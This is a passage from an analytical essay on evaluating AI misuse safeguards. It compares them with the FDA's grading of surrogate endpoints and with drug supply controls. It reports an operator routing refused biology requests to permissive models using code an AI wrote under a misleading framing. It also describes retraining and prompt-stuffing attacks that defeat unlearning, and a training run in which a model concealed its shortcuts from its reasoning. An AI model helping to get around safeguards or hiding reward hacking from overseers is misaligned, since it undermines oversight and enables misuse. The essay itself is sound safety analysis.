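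A single developer's safeguard would be much harder to evaluate. If attackers use that developer's model in 5 per cent of malware attacks, and the safeguard prevents half of those, total malware attacks fall by 2.5 per cent. Detecting a fall that small with 80 per cent probability would take about a million clients.

The firm would need monthly attack rates from at least a year before the change, the number of clients in each month, and fixed rules for classifying attacks. Researchers would also need the dates of other safeguards and new models. They could check the method by running the analysis as if the safeguard had started six months earlier. If they still found an effect, the two techniques must already have been growing at different rates. This is a concern because Anthropic found that attackers' use of AI for phishing fell over the year it studied, while their use of AI to find valid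 accounts inside a compromised network rose.

Other events could also distort the result. A new antivirus product might stop malware but not password guessing, or the firm might gain clients in an industry that attracts one kind of attack. Attackers who can no longer get help with malware might also switch to password guessing, which would raise the comparison figure and make the safeguard look more effective than it was.

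### Catastrophes that have not happened

These designs need a reasonable number of attacks. Nobody has recorded a mass-casualty biological attack carried out with AI help, so a safeguard cannot produce a visible fall in such attacks. Observed failures can still limit how high the success rate might be. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

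(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 1 per cent after 300 attempts without a success, and about 10 per cent after 30.

The attempts must be independent and reasonably alike. If the 300 came from three groups that each repeated a single flawed procedure 100 times, they would provide little more information than three attempts, for which the bound is 63 per cent.

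Estimating the success rate also requires a count of attempts. A year without a successful attack might include 300 failed attempts or none, and if there were none, it provides no information about the success rate. Without that count, one can still bound the number of successful attacks per year. If they occur independently at a constant rate, *T* years without one give an upper bound of about 3/*T* a year. For a safeguard that has been in use for one year, the bound is three catastrophic attacks a year, which is too high to be reassuring.

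Even a low bound on the success rate would not show that the safeguard had reduced it, because the rate might have been just as low with the unmodified model.

### Attributing an attack to AI help

In January 2025, a US Army special forces soldier set off an explosion in a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said that the model had given him information already available on the internet. The chat record doesn't prove that he needed ChatGPT's help.

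SecureBio expects the same difficulty with biological attacks. It thinks the first offenders will probably be people who could almost have carried out an attack without AI and got a little help from it. Proving that this help was decisive would be hard. The investigations of the 2001 anthrax letters and of Aum Shinrikyo took years, even though investigators didn't have to answer that question.

A good estimate of uplift would not show whether a particular attacker succeeded because of the model. In the earlier example, 10 in 100 people succeed unaided and 18 in 100 succeed with a model. If the model never causes a person to fail who would have succeeded without it, 8 of the 18 successes depend on it and 10 would have happened anyway. An investigator with a successful attacker's complete chat history might still be unable to tell which group that person belonged to.

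Investigators sometimes cannot be sure that an attacker used AI. Google describes one attacker's exploit, which targeted a previously unknown software flaw, as one that "we believe was developed with AI". In other cases, AI is only one part of a larger operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake Russian research centre in Latin America whose operators used ChatGPT for tasks that included creating fake leaked documents. But much of what the centre published was original work by local employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Counting this as one AI-enabled operation doesn't show how much of it would have gone ahead without AI.

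### Where people go when access is cut

Some of the scientists whom Anthropic blocked in 2026 kept trying to get help from AI models. In May, a filter blocked a request to help write a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform's developers had built a way to send refused requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days and then routed biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the routing code because the operator had described the work as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

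Other attackers prepare for losing access. A group in Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. By the time Anthropic banned the group, its members had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline without Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the company was increasingly finding people who used several AI models.

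These cases show that substitution happens, but not how often. Anthropic and OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and a person who gives up after one refusal is unlikely to be among them. A single developer cannot measure how many users switch, because it can see people leave but not where they go.

Black-market prices may provide indirect evidence. *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, a National CIO Review summary of research by Google, reports that prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Bans and identity checks could have raised prices by making access scarcer, but so could greater demand from criminals. The number of accounts sold would help to separate these explanations, since scarcity should reduce sales and stronger demand should increase them.

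Economists have used prices in this way to study illegal drugs. In May 1995, US authorities shut down two companies that may have supplied more than half of the ingredients used to make methamphetamine in the country. In *The War on Drugs* (2009), Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia measured the consequences, mainly in California. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent, admissions for drug treatment by 35 per cent, and felony arrests for methamphetamine by 50 per cent. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

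Most of these effects were temporary. The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests had nearly returned to theirs within 18 months, as producers found other sources of ingredients. A study that ended after three months would have greatly overstated the lasting benefit. The action still spared many people a hospital stay, so a temporary reduction can be worth having.

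A decade later, US states began restricting pharmacy sales of cold medicines that contain pseudoephedrine, another methamphetamine ingredient. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg could use the staggered comparison described above. In *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?* (2014), they estimate that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent, but they find no evidence that people used less of the drug. The laws mainly affected small local producers, and larger suppliers, many of them in Mexico, could meet the demand. The laws probably did reduce the fires and toxic waste that home laboratories cause, but an official who judged them by the number of laboratories would have missed that drug use did not measurably fall.

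Substitution may be easier in AI in one respect, because someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can use it indefinitely, whereas a methamphetamine producer needs new ingredients for every batch. But methamphetamine has many paying customers, so suppliers have a strong reason to replace a lost source. Stolen AI accounts have a similar market among hackers, so they may recover access just as quickly. People planning a biological attack are much rarer, but they can buy the same accounts.

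## Grading the evidence and deciding what may be claimed

Developers must decide whether to release a model, and how to describe its safeguards, long before anyone can measure an effect on attacks. Drug regulators face a similar decision when a company has shown that its drug improves a surrogate measure but hasn't shown that patients live longer or feel better. They grade the evidence that the surrogate predicts those benefits, and the grade affects what the company may do next.

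### How regulators grade a surrogate

FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* distinguishes three grades of surrogate. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation. A reasonably likely surrogate has a strong rationale, from biology or population studies, but too little clinical data to confirm it. A validated surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. According to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), this evidence usually must include several randomised trials. The group allows an exception for some measurements that are almost the disease itself. For example, clinicians regard a lasting absence of detectable hepatitis C virus after treatment as a cure, and regulators accept it based on observational studies. Refusal rates are too far removed from misuse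 to justify a similar exception.

US law ties the type of drug approval to these grades. FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* explains that a surrogate "known to predict" a benefit can support ordinary approval, while one only "reasonably likely" to predict it can support accelerated approval. Accelerated approval gets the drug to patients with a serious disease early, but the company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. If the benefit isn't confirmed, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

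The FDA's drug office recommended withdrawing the bevacizumab approval after less than three years. Other cases have stayed unresolved for longer. *Confirming Hope*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, describes eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. The FDA approved it in 2016 because a small trial showed a small rise in a muscle protein, although its advisory committee and its own scientists had recommended against approval. It later approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate. When the memo appeared, no completed study had confirmed that patients benefited.

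Many surrogates have little evidence behind them even after approval. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 FDA cancer approvals that relied on surrogates. It found no documented correlation between the surrogate and death rates for 61 per cent of the approvals, and a consistently high correlation for only 5 per cent. A correlation may be undocumented only because nobody tested for it. But FAS reports that only one of 15 FDA validation studies for cancer drugs found a strong correlation with survival.

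Surrogates also tend to make treatments look better. Weir and Taylor describe a comparison of 185 trials in leading medical journals. Of the trials using surrogates, 62 per cent reported a positive effect, compared with 37 per cent of those measuring outcomes that matter to patients. Effects in the surrogate trials were also 28 to 48 per cent larger on average. The two sets of trials tested different treatments, so the surrogates may not explain the whole gap.

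Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses how much drugs benefit patients, judges a surrogate by the correlation between treatments' effects on the surrogate and their effects on the outcome. The correlation counts as high only if the lower end of its 95 per cent confidence interval is at least 0.85, and a correlation of 0.7 or below counts as low. If a surrogate's validity remains unclear, IQWiG's *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) still allows a conclusion when the drug's effect on the surrogate exceeds the surrogate threshold effect.

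The rule is very hard to meet with few trials. In the earlier example with six safeguards, the correlation was 0.91, but the lower end of its interval was 0.38. A correlation of 0.91 would pass only with more than 50 safeguards. With five safeguards, the correlation would have to be about 0.99. According to *Review of Surrogate Endpoints' Acceptance Trends in German HTA*, German authorities accepted only six distinct surrogates across the 151 drug assessments that cited surrogates between 2011 and June 2025. AI safeguards are unlikely to meet this standard soon, so the surrogate threshold effect is the more realistic goal.

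### Tiers of evidence on biological risk

SecureBio ranks evidence about AI and biological risk in four tiers. The lowest tier is theoretical arguments, such as reasoning from the difficulties of past weapons programmes. Next come tests of a model on its own, then trials in real laboratories, then actual incidents or near-misses. SecureBio does not give demonstrations their own tier. It sees a demonstration, such as a transcript of a model's alarming advice, as a way to communicate stronger evidence, not replace it.

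These tiers rank evidence that AI is dangerous, not evidence that a safeguard works. SecureBio specifies that its second tier covers capability tests and excludes refusal tests. An attack that clearly depended on a model's help would prove the danger and show that the safeguard had failed once, but it wouldn't show how many other attempts the safeguard had stopped. Evidence about safeguards therefore needs its own scale.

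### What a developer may claim

In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest asking what a developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. They apply this to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support for ability in specialised science generally, and very little for general reasoning. The table compares claims and evidence for safeguards in the same way.

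| Evidence | Strongest honest claim | Current unlearning and refusal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A score fell (or a refusal rate rose) | "This version answered fewer of these questions correctly" or "declined more of these requests" | Most published results, including the lower hacking score of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| The change survived stress tests | "Testers with this access, skill and budget did not recover the capability" | Filtered models resisted retraining well, but most unlearned models did not. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks within its budget |
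| Users received less usable help | "These users got correct instructions for fewer steps of this task" | No direct measurement. Tests of answers after a bypass involved no users |
| A trial showed a removal effect | "The safeguard lowered these users' success at this task by X points, give or take Y" | Anthropic's 2024 trial made the right comparison but had only 30 experts in three groups |
| Changes in the score predict effects across safeguards | "For safeguards of this kind, a drop of at least X points predicts some fall in success" | Proposals only |
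| An effect appeared after release | "After we added the safeguard, these attacks fell by X per cent relative to similar attacks" | No estimate. Counts of banned accounts cannot provide one |

The rows are ordered roughly from evidence about the score to evidence about the harm, but a safeguard such as banning repeat offenders can pass a later row without passing the first. Evidence that a score predicts success would still be valuable, because it would let a developer make a modest claim about a new safeguard of the same kind without running another trial.

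On the FDA's scale, unlearning and refusal scores are candidate surrogates. Data filtering has the strongest case for being rated "reasonably likely", because a model can't easily teach a fact that was never in its training data, and retraining on ordinary text did not restore the filtered models' scores. But the Boston trial weakens the case that withholding this knowledge reduces misuse by novices, because it detected no uplift for a safeguard to remove. The case may be stronger for trained biologists, but nobody has tested them in this way.

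The University of Oxford's statement that filtering "reduces risk" goes well beyond the evidence. A defensible version would be: "Our filtered models scored close to chance on one test of hazardous biology and resisted 10,000 steps of retraining much better than unlearned models. They could still use a relevant paper pasted into the prompt." Mahato was careful to claim only that the systems he tested had intervened, not that they had withheld anything useful.

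Medical researchers now have guidance on such wording in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024), which recommends that they state their plans openly when a trial relies on a surrogate. It also recommends that they consider recording the real outcome even when the trial is too small to detect an effect on it, because the data can help validate the surrogate later or reveal unexpected harm. An AI trial that measures how much help people received could likewise record who finished the task.

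### Two kinds of error

A developer might mistakenly trust a safeguard that does nothing, or leave out one that would have helped. How much evidence it needs depends on whether it is deciding to trust a safeguard or to leave one out.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model causes $1 billion of expected harm a year if its safeguard is useless, and none if it works. The safeguard also blocks legitimate scientists, which costs $20 million a year. If the developer will release the model anyway, adding the safeguard is worthwhile as long as it has more than a 2 per cent chance of working, since 2 per cent of $1 billion is $20 million.

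Now suppose the developer has not decided whether to release the model, and that release would bring benefits of $50 million a year after subtracting the cost to scientists. These benefits exceed the expected harm only if the safeguard has more than a 95 per cent chance of working. A developer with a good test score might reasonably put the chance at 50 per cent, which is high enough to justify adding the safeguard but far too low to justify relying on it to release the model.

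SecureBio argues for acting on weak evidence when the possible harm is catastrophic. A wrong all-clear about biological weapons would do far more harm than a false alarm, and an attack could happen before the evidence is certain. It says people will have to accept more uncertainty here than in drug approval, and that critics who dismiss benchmarks altogether are demanding evidence that the field cannot produce at the current pace of releases. METR adds that filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a developer that waits for a trial to reveal a danger will start too late. Deploying filters early also gives developers time to reduce the number of legitimate questions that the filters block.

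Once people accept a weak proxy, it can take the place of better evidence. Doctors used drugs to suppress extra heartbeats for two decades before a trial showed that two of the drugs were killing patients. According to FAS, drug companies treat the FDA's list of surrogates as a guide to what the agency will accept, whatever the evidence behind each entry, and a company has little commercial reason to fund a study that might discredit the surrogate behind its own drug. An AI developer with a good WMDP score has the same incentive and may decide it doesn't need a trial or close monitoring of accounts. Some developers have already cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights.

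SecureBio's argument is a good reason to add precautions on weak evidence, but it doesn't support dropping any, because relying on a misleading score to do so could be catastrophic.

### Open weights and hosted models

Accelerated approval is tolerable because the FDA can withdraw a drug. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can similarly limit itself to a provisional claim about the safeguard until a trial has tested it. METR thinks a few months of higher risk may be acceptable if misuse is unlikely in that time. Even then, the developer cannot take back what users have already obtained. When Anthropic banned the group in Yemen that used Claude for rocket guidance, the group already had an offline toolkit.

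A developer releasing open weights needs its evidence before the release, because nobody can recall the copies. The stress tests should include retraining the model, pasting documents into the prompt, and doing both together, since the combination defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tried. A developer whose only evidence is a lower score can publish the score, but should not present it as evidence that the release is safe.

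### When a validation expires

Evidence of danger tends to last longer than evidence of safety. A reader of SecureBio's post pointed out that if one model gives uplift, a more capable successor presumably does too, so the question becomes whether the safeguards are holding. A successful safeguard trial, by contrast, applies to the model the researchers tested. In the scheme Weir and Taylor describe, the best evidence for a surrogate comes from trials with the same disease, class of treatment and comparison treatment. The equivalent for AI would be trials with a similar model, the same kind of safeguard and similar rival models, but the rival models change every few weeks.

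A relationship that held for weaker models can also fail for stronger ones. SecureBio warns that real-world effects can jump when a capability crosses a threshold, as happened when coding agents became good enough for ordinary software work. A line fitted to models below such a threshold would underestimate how much a model above it helps, and nobody knows where the thresholds for biology are.

Users also get better at working with a model, and METR notes that outside developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful. A trial at release could therefore find little uplift for a safeguard to remove, while a trial a year later could find a good deal.

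A score can also lose its value because developers use it to choose or train their models. Suppose a developer makes ten versions of a model, each with an 85 per cent chance of completing any task on a 41-task hacking test. The developer tests each version once and keeps the one with the lowest score. That version will score about 76 per cent on average, although it is no worse at hacking than the other nine. The developer can correct for this by testing the chosen version again on new tasks.

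Training a model directly against the score is more serious, because it can change the relationship between the score and the outcome. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, the abstract of a talk, argues that a correlation between a surrogate and its target does not show whether the two will keep improving together as the pressure to improve the surrogate grows. Improving the surrogate is useful only while the target improves too, and a correlation from earlier data cannot show when that will stop.

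Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example from a small training run. A penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning satisfying the grading system without properly doing the task, also affected the model's written reasoning. Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's actual solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Yet terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone who used those terms as a proxy would have seen a large improvement.

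If those signs are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run with the penalty was not part of any model Google released, and one small run cannot show how often this happens.

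Refusal training could go wrong in the same way. If a developer rewards a model for replies that an automatic judge marks as refusals, the model may learn to open with an apology and then give most of the help. The refusal rate would rise while users received as much help as before. Developers can reduce this risk by reserving some tests that they don't use for training or for choosing between model versions, and by having people read a sample of the replies.

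### Revalidating benchmarks twice a year

METR proposes checking benchmarks against trials about twice a year to keep the evidence from going out of date. A trial for every release is impractical because companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and four new frontier models came out while the Boston trial was running. Each round would therefore test several models together, and the rounds could become more frequent later. If policymakers needed constant evidence, researchers could keep recruiting participants and give them new models as they came out. AI companies could jointly fund the trials, or government AI safety institutes could run them.

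METR designed this to measure uplift, so validating safeguard scores would mean adding safeguarded versions to each round. Two rounds a year with four safeguards each would provide eight comparisons a year. IQWiG's rule would require at least 50, which would take over six years to collect, and the earliest results would be obsolete by then. More realistically, researchers could use each round to check predictions that developers had registered based on their safeguard scores.

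METR also advises companies to think in advance about which results would require them to add safeguards. Developers could treat claims the same way, for example by announcing that a claim about a safeguard lapses after six months, or as soon as they release a substantially stronger model, unless a new trial supports it. FAS wants the FDA to re-examine its surrogates every year and to have explicit authority to retire those that fail. AI developers would mostly have to impose such a rule on themselves, and they have the same commercial reasons as drug companies to delay the trial.
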